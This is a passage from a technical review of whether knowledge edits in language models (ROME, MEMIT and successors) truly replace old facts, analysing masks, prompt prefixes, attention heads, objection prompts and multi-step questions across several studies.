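Each weight in the edited matrix is the sum of a pretrained weight and a change made by the edit, so setting it to zero deletes both. The mask mostly deletes weights that the edit changed little, which suggests that it doesn't work by finding the edit and removing it. In GPT-2 XL, only 18% of the deleted weights had received large updates, and the average change at the deleted positions was about a tenth of the average over the whole matrix. In LLaMA-3.2, it was about a seventh.

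The researchers conclude that the mask targets pathways that edits depend on. It could equally be acting as a second edit, one that shifts the layer's output towards original answers by removing pretrained weights. One of their own comparisons points to this explanation. Setting the largest weights of the edited matrix to zero brought back the original answer far more often than restoring those weights to their values from before the edit. Restoring the old values only undoes part of the edit, so the extra reversals must come from losing the pretrained weights.

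Perplexity on Wikipedia text, for which lower is better, gives another indication.

| Method and model | Unedited | Edited | Edited and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 17.80 | 44.51 | 25.68 |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 | 9.46 | 9.59 | 10.14 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 7.43 | 8.07 | 7.76 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 17.80 | 17.90 | 19.00 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 | 9.46 | 10.78 | 12.53 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 7.43 | 7.66 | 7.74 |

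Applying the mask moves perplexity part of the way back to the unedited model's level in two of the six settings, most of all where ROME had seriously damaged the model. In the other four, the masked model's perplexity is further from that level than the edited model's was. The changes are mostly small, so the mask doesn't seriously damage the model, but it doesn't just undo the edit either, since that would return perplexity to the unedited level.

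Targeted deletion of the edit works well when the original matrix is available for comparison. Zeroing the 30% of weights with the largest updates reversed more than 90% of edits in both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2. Deleting whole rows or columns was much less efficient, and restoring the original answer in 90% of cases required removing 90 to 100% of the matrix.

That last result would be interesting if it holds when the weights are set to zero rather than restored to their old values. It would mean that the model can prefer the original answer with almost no help from the edited layer, so other components must be able to support that answer. However, setting the whole edited matrix to zero in a ROME-edited model gives exactly the same model as setting that matrix to zero in an unedited one. The experiment would therefore show that other components of the unedited model can support the answer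 without that matrix, but it couldn't show that they were doing so while the edit was in place.

### Attention after masking

The researchers also applied the mask and repeated the residual stream decomposition that had revealed the spikes in attention's contribution. In GPT-2 XL, the large contribution from the ROME-edited MLP disappeared, and attention contributed much less in the layers after that MLP. Other MLPs contributed about as much as they do in the unedited model. In LLaMA-3.2, the late attention spikes and the burst of MLP activity that followed them disappeared. Masking MEMIT edits similarly reduced the attention spike in GPT-2 XL and removed the one in LLaMA-3.2.

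They take this as direct evidence that edits succeed because of overattention. But the mask acts on the edited MLP, and everything later in the network depends on that MLP's output. Removing the signal at its source should therefore remove all its effects, including any that did not affect the answer.

Replacement would produce the same pattern, because heads that read at their usual strength would also pass on less once the mask weakens the new value. Wang and colleagues tested the strength of attention more directly by penalizing overattention, and the penalty hardly reduced edit success.

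In LLaMA-3.2, the late burst of MLP activity disappears along with the edited signal, so it is a response to the edit rather than a separate process in the same layers. The response probably passes through attention, as the researchers believe, but this comparison can't establish that.

### Editing with the mask in place

The final experiment in *One Mask to Rule Them All* tests whether editing depends on the masked weights by applying the mask to the forward pass while ROME makes its edit. Editing success fell from 98% to 38%, and it dropped for every type of relation.

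This result is stronger than the reversal results in one respect. A mask trained to undo finished edits might have relied on some accidental feature of them, in which case ROME could have made the edit in a slightly different way. ROME failed to do this for most facts.

Still, the drop doesn't show that overattention is necessary. The mask blocks weights in an MLP, so it interferes with writing the new value. An edit needs to write that value whether it works by replacement or by capturing attention.

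ROME's formula also does not correct for a mask. It chooses the update so that the full matrix returns the new value for the subject's key, and if some of the weights are missing, the matrix returns something else. A version of ROME that solved for the update using only the remaining weights would be a fairer test of whether the layer has other ways to store the fact. Applying a random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from deleting these weights in particular.

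The remaining 38% is also hard to interpret because it may overstate how many answers the blocked edits changed. If success means that the new answer is more probable than the original, and the test used GPT-2 XL, about 22% of the facts may have passed without any editing. Any blocked edits that did succeed must have used weights outside the mask, which would mean that the masked weights are important to most ROME edits but that some can succeed without them.

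## Prompts and attention heads that bring back the original answer

Adding text to the prompt, unlike deleting weights, leaves the edited model unchanged. If the added text brings back the original answer, the edited model must still be able to produce that answer. The model may do so because it retains the old association, or only because it tends to repeat words from the prompt.

### Three prefixes that undo an edit

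Xie and colleagues call an edit superficial if the edited model $f'$ gives the new answer to a question $x$ but goes back to the original when an attack prefix $a$ comes first:

$$f'(x) = o^*, \qquad f'(a \oplus x) = o$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. They tested three kinds of prefix, all built around the original answer:

- up to three sentences from its Wikipedia summary
- the answer itself, repeated several times
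- a question that contains the old fact, like the one about Joe Biden

The table shows how often each prefix made LLaMA3-8B-Instruct give the original answer to a CounterFact question. PMET is a successor to MEMIT.

| Editor | Summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| PMET | 70.3% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

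No prefix works best in every case. On a second dataset, ZsRE, the question worked 52.7% of the time against ROME, while the other two prefixes worked about a third of the time.

These rates don't measure how common superficial edits are, because Xie and colleagues tested only cases that had already reverted under at least one of three editors. They took facts that the unedited model answered correctly, edited them with ROME and kept only the cases in which a prefix brought back the original answer. They then did the same with MEMIT and with MEND, and pooled the results. PMET and AlphaEdit weren't used in the selection but still have the highest rates for summaries and repetition, so the weakness isn't limited to the editors used to find the cases.

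They don't calculate how many questions worked against more than one editor, but the selection allows an estimate. For questions, the rates for ROME, MEMIT and MEND are 38.4%, 37.2% and 33.7%, which add up to 109%. If the final test repeated the conditions of the selection, every question worked against at least one of these editors, so at most about 9% can have worked against more than one. The same question about the same fact thus usually brought back the original answer after one edit but not after another. In many of these cases, a slightly different edit would probably have changed the result.

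### What a prefix changes inside the model

To find out where a prefix acts, Xie and colleagues ran the edited model on the question with and without the prefix. They then repeated the run without the prefix, replacing one vector with the vector from the same token and layer of the prefixed run. They did this at the last subject token and at the last token of the prompt.

At the subject, the replacement had its effect in the earlier layers. It made the new answer considerably less probable, but not less probable than the original answer. At the last position, it had its effect in the later layers and made the original answer more probable than the new one.

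Some of the effect at the last position is guaranteed, because the output depends only on the final vector there. Replacing that vector with the one from the prefixed run must reproduce that run's answer. The informative result is the depth at which the reversal begins.

The result at the subject is better evidence of where the original answer comes from. It suggests that attention heads need the prefix itself, which is absent from the plain run. If the prefix worked mainly by reviving the old association at the subject, the replacement vector should have carried that association into the plain run, and later heads should have extracted the original answer. This isn't conclusive, because a replacement at one layer leaves the other tokens unchanged.

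Xie and colleagues also read the subject vector with the logit lens. Adding a prefix to the question lowered the new answer's score there, especially in layers 5 to 15. The original answer ranked below the new one throughout the earlier layers. They conclude that the prefix weakens the new answer at the subject and does little to strengthen the original one.

The first half of that conclusion fits the algebra of the edit, since text before the subject can lower the key-match coefficient. The second half is less certain, because a low rank at the subject position doesn't show that the old information is missing. Geva and colleagues found that even an unedited model's eventual answer ranks low there on average.

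### Late heads that write the original answer

The rest of the effect comes from attention at the last position. Xie and colleagues applied the logit lens to the inputs and outputs of each MLP and of each layer's attention output matrix. MLP outputs favoured the original answer less than their inputs did, but in some late attention layers, such as layer 27 in the ROME-edited LLaMA3, the output favoured it much more than the input.

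These comparisons are hard to interpret. An MLP's input includes everything that earlier layers have added, whereas its output is a single new contribution, so a lower reading for the output doesn't mean that the MLP suppresses the original answer. The input to an attention output matrix is a row of results from separate heads, each in its own coordinates, which the logit lens isn't designed to read. The high readings for the attention outputs are still meaningful by themselves, because those vectors go straight into the residual stream.

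Xie and colleagues set the output of the chosen late attention layers to zero during the prefixed run, then copied the last-position vectors into the plain run as before. The original answer no longer overtook the new one, which is causal evidence that these layers help bring it back.

They next looked for individual heads whose output, read with the logit lens, gave the original answer a probability above 0.1. They removed all of these heads together and measured the average probability of each answer after a prefix.

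| Model and editor | Original answer, before and after removal | New answer, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, ROME | 57.17%, 35.58% | 16.49%, 20.71% |
| LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT | 56.90%, 37.36% | 15.68%, 18.38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 57.83%, 36.52% | 11.84%, 17.57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 57.54%, 32.40% | 12.21%, 26.08% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ROME | 55.71%, 39.99% | 13.99%, 21.40% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MEMIT | 55.03%, 37.25% | 13.79%, 22.24% |

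The heads help bring back the original answer, but they are only part of the cause. After the heads were removed, the original answer was still more probable on average than the new one in all six settings. Removing them also weakened the original answer more than it restored the edit. In the ROME-edited LLaMA3, the original answer lost 21.6 percentage points and the new one gained only 4.2, so about 17 points went to other tokens. We'd expect this if the prefix had also weakened the new answer at the subject, where removing late heads can't repair it.

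Heads below the threshold may account for some of the remaining support, and self-repair may have replaced some of the removed heads' contribution. Removing the same number of other late heads would be a useful comparison, because the procedure specifically selects heads that write the original answer.

Xie and colleagues then split each head's output matrix into its singular components, each of which writes in one fixed direction. They ranked the directions by how much each raised the original answer in the logit lens and kept the top 5% or 10%. For head 6 of layer 31 in the ROME-edited LLaMA3, the top 10% put the original answer among the five highest-scoring tokens in 73.5% of cases and the new answer in only 1.5%.

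Most of that gap arises because Xie and colleagues chose directions that supported the original answer. The removal experiment is more informative. When they removed the top 10% of directions in the heads they had identified, the original answer's probability fell from 61.4% to 48.6%, and the new answer's rose from 16.1% to 22.7%.

Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that the singular vectors encode the original knowledge. But the vectors only show how a head writes "Biden". Like the heads themselves, they don't show where the name came from. *One Mask to Rule Them All* cites this work as an example of overattention, though the experiments measure what the heads write, not how strongly they attend to anything.

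### Copying the answer from the prompt

*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) describes contextual entrainment, in which a language model gives a higher logit to a token that has already appeared in the prompt, even if the token is random. The token's meaning also influences the effect, and specific attention heads contribute to it.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models from seven families and found that putting a whole sentence in the prompt also makes the model more likely to produce it, even when the sentence is false. The effect was weaker in larger models. Between 2% and 4% of the attention heads controlled it, and turning those heads off reduced it without hurting performance.

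This could explain much of what Xie and colleagues saw, since all three prefixes contain the original answer. The late heads also seem more likely to perform a general function than to store particular facts, because the same heads turn up across many facts and two editors. In LLaMA3, Xie and colleagues analyse the singular vectors of six late heads after ROME edits and of five after MEMIT edits, and all five are among the six.

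Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found something similar for entrainment. They searched for the responsible heads separately in 19 kinds of word relation and found many of the same heads each time. Removing the heads found with one relation also reduced entrainment in others, especially similar ones. A direct test would be to find the entrainment heads in an edited model using unrelated prompts, then check whether the same heads restore original answers. An overlap would support the copying explanation but wouldn't prove it, since a head that copies might also recall facts.

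A better control, suggested earlier, is to name a different answer of the same type in the prefix and see whether the edited model switches to it as often as to the original answer. Another option is to name a false answer in the prefix given to an unedited model and see how often the model copies it instead of giving the correct answer.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, come closest to running these controls. They asked GPT-4o mini to write short sentences that lead naturally into CounterFact prompts. Some sentences name the original or the new answer, while others contain only a related word, such as "FIBA", the international basketball federation, when the original answer is "basketball". The table shows how often LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's continuation contained the new answer but not the original, before editing and after 1,000 MEMIT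 edits.

| Sentence before the prompt | Unedited model | After MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 90.9% |
| Names the new answer | 40.1% | 93.6% |
| Related to the new answer | 13.0% | 88.0% |
| Names the original answer | 0.4% | 46.4% |
| Related to the original answer | 0.9% | 72.7% |

The unedited model should not associate the new answer with the subject, and its original association is intact. Naming the new answer in the prompt still raised the rate at which the model gave that answer by 39 percentage points. After editing, naming the original answer lowered the edit's success rate by 44.5 points. For Mistral-7B, the figures are 32 and 36 points. Because the effects before and after editing are similar in size, copying from the prompt could account for most of the loss after editing.

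The comparison is imperfect because the two figures count different things. After editing, a continuation fails if it mentions the original answer anywhere in 50 tokens, even if it gave the new answer first. It also fails if it gives neither answer, so not every failure is a return of the original answer. In the unedited model, a continuation doesn't count if it contains both answers, so the figure may understate copying.

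Edited and unedited models may also treat their prompts differently. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that editing many facts one after another changes how much a model relies on its own memory versus a document, even for facts that nobody edited. This is a reason to prefer the control that names a different answer, since it uses the same edited model throughout.

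### Returns that copying cannot explain

A prompt can weaken an edit even when it doesn't contain the original answer, so the model can't be copying that answer from the prompt. In Park and colleagues' experiment, related words alone lowered MEMIT's success rate from 90.9% to 72.7%. In one of their examples, a model edited to say that Tim Cook works for Amazon again says that he works for Apple after the question "Who's in charge of developing the iPhone?" The logit lens shows "Apple" emerging gradually in the later layers, similar to the late restoration that Xie and colleagues describe.

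The model must be getting "Apple" from its weights, but not necessarily from the association that the edit changed. The weights also store the fact that Apple makes the iPhone, which no edit has changed. A head could retrieve "Apple" from the word "iPhone" without using any stored information about Tim Cook.

Related words can promote an answer even when the model doesn't associate that answer with the subject. In the unedited model, words related to the new answer raised its rate from 1.3% to 13.0%. The 18-point drop after words related to the original answer is larger than this 11.7-point rise, but not by enough to show that an old association has survived.

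Park and colleagues tested whether any added text would have made the edits fail as often. When they presented the sentences as a user's message and checked only the first ten tokens of the reply, MEMIT edits succeeded in 73.9% of cases after words related to the original answer, 85.2% when random words replaced the related ones, and 87.4% after random contexts. The relation to the original answer therefore matters, at least in a chat. Without the chat format, related words lowered success by less than two percentage points compared with random words.

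Their own editing method, CoRE, provides some evidence that two separate processes are involved. MEMIT computes its new value using prefixes that start with common words such as "The" or "Because". CoRE uses prefixes built from the subject and the two answers, and it makes the edit more stable by penalising differences between the model's internal states after different prefixes. With CoRE, related words lowered the score by 9 points instead of 18, but naming the original answer still lowered it by 37 points instead of 44.5. We'd expect this pattern if related words mostly weaken the edited signal, while a name gives late heads something to copy.

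The best evidence that the original answer can return without being copied from the context comes from Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*. They put a Wikipedia profile of the subject before the prompt, with the original answer removed. In a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, the original answer came back in 26.3% of cases after ROME edits and 14.5% after MEMIT edits. Placing another subject's profile in front, so that the topic changed partway through, lowered these rates to 20.8% and 12.0%.

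A model could still infer the original answer from the profile alone. Someone who reads that an actress was born in Paris and made her career there would guess that her first language is French, and an unedited model could do the same for a subject absent from its training data. Replacing the subject's name in the profile and the question with an invented one would show how often this happens. Until someone subtracts that rate, 26.3% is an upper limit on how often the old association itself returned in this test.

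In related work on unlearning, Xie and colleagues trained LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct to forget information about 50 topics, one at a time, using gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the unwanted text less likely. For questions that the model then declined to answer, they searched automatically for a string of text that made it answer correctly again when added to the question. They found 50 such cases across 26 topics.

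Late attention heads were active here too. Removing the top 5% of the directions that supported the original answer lowered its probability from 54.0% to 35.1%, and removing the top 10% lowered it to 29.0%. Because the search optimises for the answer, the added string might contain pieces of it. If it doesn't, these heads are restoring something from the weights, which would show that they can do more than copy. But a model that has learned to decline has no new answer competing with the old one, so the result may not apply to edited facts.

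### Doubt, negation and other failures

A model can fail to give the new answer without giving the original. Many tests don't separate these outcomes, but Ma and colleagues score the new and original answers separately. The table shows their results for the same Llama model. Each cell gives the score for the new answer, then the score for the original.

| Prompt | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded statement | 74.7%, 2.2% | 78.2%, 2.0% |
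| Sentence with a blank to fill in | 66.7%, 8.1% | 73.4%, 5.5% |
| Profile of the subject, then a question using a pronoun | 21.3%, 34.9% | 39.6%, 27.3% |
| Objection to the new answer | 16.9%, 40.7% | 24.2%, 33.9% |

The two scores can overlap, since they add up to more than 100% for some other editors. Subtracting both from 100% therefore gives roughly the minimum share of cases with neither answer. For reworded statements after ROME edits, that minimum is 23%, while the original answer returned in 2.2% of cases. So almost all of the accuracy lost on rewordings comes from cases with neither answer, and a low generalisation score is very weak evidence of resurfacing. Objections often bring back the original answer, but under both editors at least about 42% of cases end with neither answer.

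Ma and colleagues used two kinds of objection, whose wording Cao and colleagues reproduce. The first gives the new answer, protests that it must be wrong and asks for the correct one. The second also states the old fact and includes a reply that agrees and apologises, then asks again. Only the second names the original answer, so copying from the prompt can explain why a model returns to that answer after the second objection but not after the first.

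Both versions contain the claim that the model's answer is wrong. A model that follows instructions should then give a different answer, whether or not it still stores the old fact. To test whether it does, an experimenter would have to check whether the replacement is the original answer more often than another plausible answer of the same type. It would also help to raise the same objections with an unedited model about facts it answers correctly. If that model changes its answers just as readily, it has a general tendency to change them when challenged.

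Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the two prompts on 120 CounterFact edits and counted how often the model still gave the new answer. They also tested their own method, MEGA, and an earlier one from *SAKE* (2025). Both methods steer activations while the model runs and change no weights.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, plain objection | GPT-2 XL, objection with old fact | LLaMA2-7B, plain objection | LLaMA2-7B, objection with old fact |
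|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 17% | 3% | 1% | 66% |
| ROME | 36% | 7% | 3% | 41% |
| MEMIT | 25% | 3% | 12% | 54% |
| SAKE | 99% | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| MEGA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

In GPT-2 XL, stating the old fact damaged the weight edits more than the plain objection did, as we would expect if the model copies from the prompt. In LLaMA2-7B, the plain objection did far more damage, although it never mentions the original answer. The old association may not have returned, though. *SAKE* points out that the plain objection is repetitive and often makes models repeat their input, and Cao and colleagues count any reply without the new answer as a failure.

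Copying can also inflate these scores, because both prompts contain the new answer. After fine-tuning, LLaMA2-7B gave the new answer to only 45% of the plain questions, but gave it after 66% of the objections that state the old fact. The gap was larger for one early-layer version of steering in GPT-2 XL, which produced the new answer on 16% of the plain questions and after 100% of the plain objections. The 100% can't come from a robust edit, since the edit had mostly failed on the plain questions.

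The steering methods SAKE and MEGA erase nothing, yet the new answer survives at least 92% of the objections. A good score therefore does not show that an edit erased the original answer.

Longer conversations produce a similar mixture of failures. Ma and colleagues made 50 successful MEMIT edits to Llama-2-7B-chat and had GPT-4 play a user who approached each edited fact through related topics without giving away the new answer. Human annotators judged that the model went back to the original answer in 38% of the dialogues and denied the new answer without settling on either one in another 22%. In one example, the edit made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*. The model correctly recalled that Dawkins is a biologist, which the edit hadn't changed, and then contradicted itself about the book. His profession made the new answer implausible, and a conflict like this could lead a model to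 abandon the new answer even without recalling that Stephen King wrote the book.

Negation causes the opposite problem, in which the model gives the new answer where it shouldn't and the original doesn't return. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) edits models with a statement and tests them with its negation, or the other way round. The edited models still tended to produce the edit's target. For example, if an edit makes English someone's first language, the model may also complete "This person's first language is not" with "English".

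This is unsurprising given how ROME and MEMIT work. A "not" that follows the subject's name can't affect the subject's key, so the edit adds the same vector as before, and only later layers can take the negation into account. Unedited models may also handle such prompts poorly, so the edit may not be the only cause. If the model answered "French" instead, that wouldn't count as the original answer resurfacing, because "is not French" is correct after the edit.

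## Old answers in multi-step questions

A question can depend on an edited fact without naming the fact's subject. Suppose an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford, and the edited model then reads the prompt "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". To use the edit, the model has to get from Barcelona to Spain, and from Spain to its new capital. It could answer with:

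- Hartford, which follows from the new fact
- Madrid, which follows from the old one
- Spain, the intermediate entity, if it stops after the first step
- something else, such as Lisbon

The prompt mentions neither Madrid nor Hartford, so a model that answers "Madrid" can't be copying the name from it. Such questions are therefore a cleaner test of what is left in the weights than a prefix that names the old answer. However, most studies report only how often the model answers "Hartford", so when accuracy is low, we can't tell which wrong answers it gave.

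### Looking up a subject the question doesn't name

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, use the Spain example to explain why edits to early layers often fail on these questions. They first studied unedited GPT-J, using facts it had already learned. At the last token of two-step prompts, the logit lens showed the intermediate subject (here, Spain) peaking at layers 15 to 17 and the final answer at layers 21 to 24. When the prompt named the subject, the subject had no clear peak before the answer emerged.

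They then tested whether the answer depends on the intermediate subject. They changed the last token's vector at one layer at a time so that the subject's tokens got the lowest score in the vocabulary, and added a correction intended to keep the answer's score at that layer the same. At layers 17 to 19, this made the model less likely to output the answer. Doing the same to an unrelated token had no significant effect. Later layers therefore seem to use the intermediate subject to produce the answer.

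A similar experiment on the MLPs alone had an effect at layers 17 to 21. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these deeper MLPs retrieve the capital at the last token, much as early MLPs do at the subject's token when the subject appears in the question. They found a similar pattern in LLaMA-2-7B.

The MLP experiment is harder to interpret than the first. Its written definition says that it changes an MLP's output and then reads the answer from that same output, after any lookup has already happened. But the caption for the corresponding single-step experiment refers to the MLP's input. Changing the input would properly test lookup, so the result is good evidence only if the researchers did that.

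Their account, if right, explains why an early edit fails. PMET, the editing method they tested, changes layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. In the Barcelona prompt, "Spain" becomes prominent at the last token only around layer 15, so the edited layers probably never receive the key for Spain and the edit adds almost nothing. The MLPs in layers 17 to 21 do receive information about Spain, but their weights are unchanged and can still return Madrid.

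The old association would then persist outside the edited layers, even if the edit had fully replaced it inside them. The old and new associations wouldn't have to compete on the plain question "What is the capital of Spain?", because the model answers that question mostly with its early layers.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, found a partly similar division among the attention heads of GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They changed the subject of 100 two-step questions, then restored each head's original output and measured how far this brought back the intermediate entity or the final answer. Heads that mainly helped restore the intermediate entity had a median layer of 23, compared with layer 31 for heads that mainly helped restore the final answer. But 31 of the 54 heads with noticeable effects helped substantially with both. They measured the intermediate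 entity by asking the first step as a separate question, so the experiment doesn't show that the model forms this entity while answering the full question.

### How often the old answer returns

The position of the edited fact in the chain strongly affects accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that, on one set of two-step questions, GPT-J gave the correct new answer 64.3% of the time after PMET edits to the first fact, but only 2.9% after edits to the second.

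Zhang and colleagues also counted old answers in a larger test on MQuAKE-3K, a benchmark of two- to four-step questions whose answers should change after an edit. The table groups the questions by where the edits fall in the chain, and some questions involve several edits. Their own method, IFMET, follows PMET's early edit with a second one at layers 16 to 20.

| Position of the edits | Answer | Unedited | After PMET | After IFMET |
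|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the chain (1,824 questions) | Old | 38.4% | 23.6% | 20.2% |
| | New | 6.0% | 12.1% | 20.2% |
| Middle (390) | Old | 35.9% | 35.7% | 34.3% |
| | New | 16.9% | 16.1% | 15.3% |
| Late (786) | Old | 44.3% | 41.9% | 24.3% |
| | New | 7.0% | 6.5% | 33.4% |

When the edited fact came late in the chain, PMET hardly changed how often GPT-J gave the old or the new answer. The model still gave the old answer in 41.9% of cases, only 2.4 percentage points less than before the edit, so many of its wrong answers were the old ones. About half of its answers were neither old nor new, but this was also true before editing, so most of those errors probably come from the model's difficulty with multi-step questions.

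Edits early in the chain had a different effect. PMET lowered the rate of old answers by 14.8 points but raised the rate of new ones by only 6.1, so the model must have given other answers more often. Some of these may have named the new intermediate entity, but Zhang and colleagues don't categorize them.

With chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its steps before answering, PMET still produced 43.2% old answers and only 11.9% new ones for facts late in the chain. This is hard to explain by deep lookup alone, because once the model has written "The capital of Spain is", it has named the edited subject and the early edit should work. GPT-J may not have written useful steps, or the preceding text may have weakened the edit. Reading the steps would show which of these happened.

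The old answer could also come from a different fact. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-2 and TinyLLaMA, a small open model, could often skip the intermediate entity. The models could still answer correctly when the researchers deleted the text for the first step and kept only the starting subject and the second relation. A model might also associate Barcelona directly with Madrid. Editing Spain's capital probably wouldn't change that association at any layer, so the answer "Madrid" wouldn't show that the old fact about Spain had survived.

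Zhang and colleagues' interventions suggest that the intermediate subject matters for at least some questions, but the shortcut may still account for some of the old answers. An experimenter could estimate how many by keeping only the questions that the unedited model gets wrong when the linking text is missing.

### Editing the deeper layers

IFMET tests the explanation by editing the deeper layers. It uses a two-step prompt whose last step is the edited fact, and changes the MLPs to produce the new answer at the prompt's last token. The late-chain results in the table improved considerably, and the new answer became more common than the old one.

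Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table shows the results for single edits on a subset of the benchmark.

| Method | Multi-step accuracy | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| PMET | 15.9% | 88.2% |
| IFMET | 28.4% | 99.6% |
| IFMET with a single-step prompt for the deep edit | 17.7% | 100% |
| IFMET with the two-step prompt applied to early layers | 15.1% | 99.6% |
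| Deep edit only | 23.1% | 66.6% |

Editing deeper weights barely helps when the edit uses a single-step prompt. The edit also has to respond to the vector that a two-step question produces at the last token, as the key-match algebra implies.

The results don't establish that the deep MLPs stored the old fact. IFMET trains them to give the new answer on two-step prompts, and successful edits are poor evidence about where a fact was stored. MQuAKE's facts and IFMET's two-step prompts both draw on Wikidata, so some prompts may use the same linking fact as a test question. IFMET did no better than PMET on edits in the middle of the chain, perhaps because the deep edit comes too late for the model to take another step.

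*ACE* takes a similar approach at the level of individual MLP neurons. It distinguishes query neurons, which activate other neurons in later layers, from value neurons, whose outputs favour the answer. Disabling the 100 most important query neurons in layer 16 of GPT-J lowered performance on two-step questions by 46.2%, and disabling those in layer 18 lowered it by 61.9%. The number of active value neurons in layers 17 to 19 fell from 77 to 17. This supports the idea that an intermediate subject triggers further lookup. However, the paper elsewhere places GPT-J's value neurons in layers 28 to 30, even though the model has only 28 layers.

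The ACE method edits the layers that contain the most important neurons of each type. On GPT-J, its average multi-step accuracy was 46.5%, compared with 37.0% for PMET and 38.6% for MEMIT. On Qwen3-8B, ACE averaged 58.2%, PMET 20.8% and MEMIT 18.7%. But on GPT-J questions that depended on a single edit, ACE reached 45.3% and MEMIT 64.3%.

ACE uses only questions that the models could answer before editing, with a baseline accuracy of over 98%. This improves on the IFMET test because poor reasoning in the unedited model explains few of the errors. But the comparison reports only accuracy on the new answers, so it doesn't show whether the old answers resurfaced.

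### Updating attention as well as MLPs

Zhao and colleagues argue that the problem comes partly from how information moves through the model. Their method, MCircKE, first looks for the connections that matter most when the unedited model answers the full multi-step question. It then trains small updates to the attention and MLP matrices that those connections use, and freezes the rest. The researchers compared this with updating other parts of GPT-2 Large on 1,000 MQuAKE cases.

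| Parts updated | Single-step accuracy | Multi-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 26.35% | 15.13% |
| All MLPs | 58.85% | 26.00% |
| Whole model | 61.40% | 39.30% |
| MCircKE's circuit | 73.17% | 67.73% |

The MLP-only condition could change every MLP, including the deep ones, and still did poorly on multi-step questions, so frozen deep MLPs can't explain the failure. But training may not have changed the deep MLPs in a useful way. The standard version of MCircKE trains only on the single-step statement of the new fact. If the MLP-only condition did the same, nothing in its training would have made the deep MLPs return the new answer when the subject emerges at the last token. IFMET's deep edit with a single-step prompt failed in much the same way.

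Zhao and colleagues conclude that an edit must update the components that route information as well as the stored facts. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. The whole-model condition could update everything in MCircKE's circuit and still scored 28 points lower, so restricting the training to fewer parts must matter as well. MCircKE also chooses those parts using the chain of facts behind the question, information that the MLP-only condition didn't have. A fairer test would update only the MLPs in the circuit, then add the circuit's attention matrices.

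The benefit was smaller in a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, where MCircKE's multi-step accuracy was 46.2%, compared with 39.0% for ROME. As with ACE, these accuracy figures don't show how often old answers resurfaced. The MLP-only condition got 74% of multi-step questions wrong, but those wrong answers could include many old answers or very few.

### When the new answer takes over

An edit can also fail on multi-step questions because the new answer is too strong. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, an edit changes the home country of the fashion designer Thierry Mugler from France to China. The correct completion of "The official currency of the home country of Thierry Mugler is" would then be the yuan, while the old fact would give the euro. The edited model instead answers "China", and it does the same when asked for the country's capital.

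Unlike the Barcelona prompt, this one names the edited subject, so the edit is active from the start. In the unedited model, a mover head extracted the answer to the second step, but after the edit it extracted "China". The model failed to use the new answer as an intermediate step, but it didn't return to the old one. Yao and colleagues give no failure rate, so this example doesn't show how common the failure is.

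This kind of failure is unsurprising with ROME, because it searches for a new value without testing whether later layers can use that value to retrieve China's currency.

He and colleagues measured a similar effect in GPT-J after using ROME to edit the first fact in two-step questions. They counted the questions the model got right, then removed the edit's new object, which is the intermediate answer, from the model's predictions and counted again. For edits at layer 5, this raised the number of correct answers from 85 to 121, so the new object had been blocking the right answer in 36 cases, where the model gave the new object and not the old answer. The counts don't match the accuracy figures elsewhere in the paper, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

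To address multi-step failures, they propose redundant editing, which writes the same fact into several layers between 5 and 20. They compute a separate ROME edit for each layer, as if no other layer were being edited, and then put all the edited layers into the same model. The table shows results for two-step questions and locality scores on CounterFact.

| Edited layers | Two-step accuracy, first fact edited | Two-step accuracy, second fact edited | Locality |
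|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5 and 20 | 27.5% | 6.4% | 60.8% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

When only one layer is edited, an early layer works better for the first fact and a late layer for the second. This agrees with the idea that models look up the two facts in order. Averaged over the two columns, six copies raised accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%. But the entire gain came from questions where the second fact was edited, and accuracy fell on questions where the first fact was edited.

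He and colleagues believe that extra copies help because they give the model more ways to connect the two facts. But the copies also make the new object much stronger, which could produce the same results. When an edit changes the second fact, the new object is the correct final answer, so a model that gives it too readily will score well on these questions and badly when the new object is only an intermediate step. The damage to neighbouring subjects also suggests that the new object is too strong, as does the rise in the share of otherwise correct answers it blocks, from 30% with one edited layer to 56% with six.

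After six-layer edits to the second fact, the edited models still answered 50.1% of the unedited first-step questions correctly, so they weren't giving the new object to every question. But He and colleagues don't count how many of the errors were old answers, so the gain in two-step accuracy doesn't show that the old answer had been returning before the extra copies, let alone that the old association had been replaced. A simple control would be to ask for the capital of the country where Lyon is located. If the model also answered "Hartford" to that question, its correct answer about Barcelona would be poor evidence that it had used the edited fact about Spain.

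## Where an edit is trained and what later training does to it

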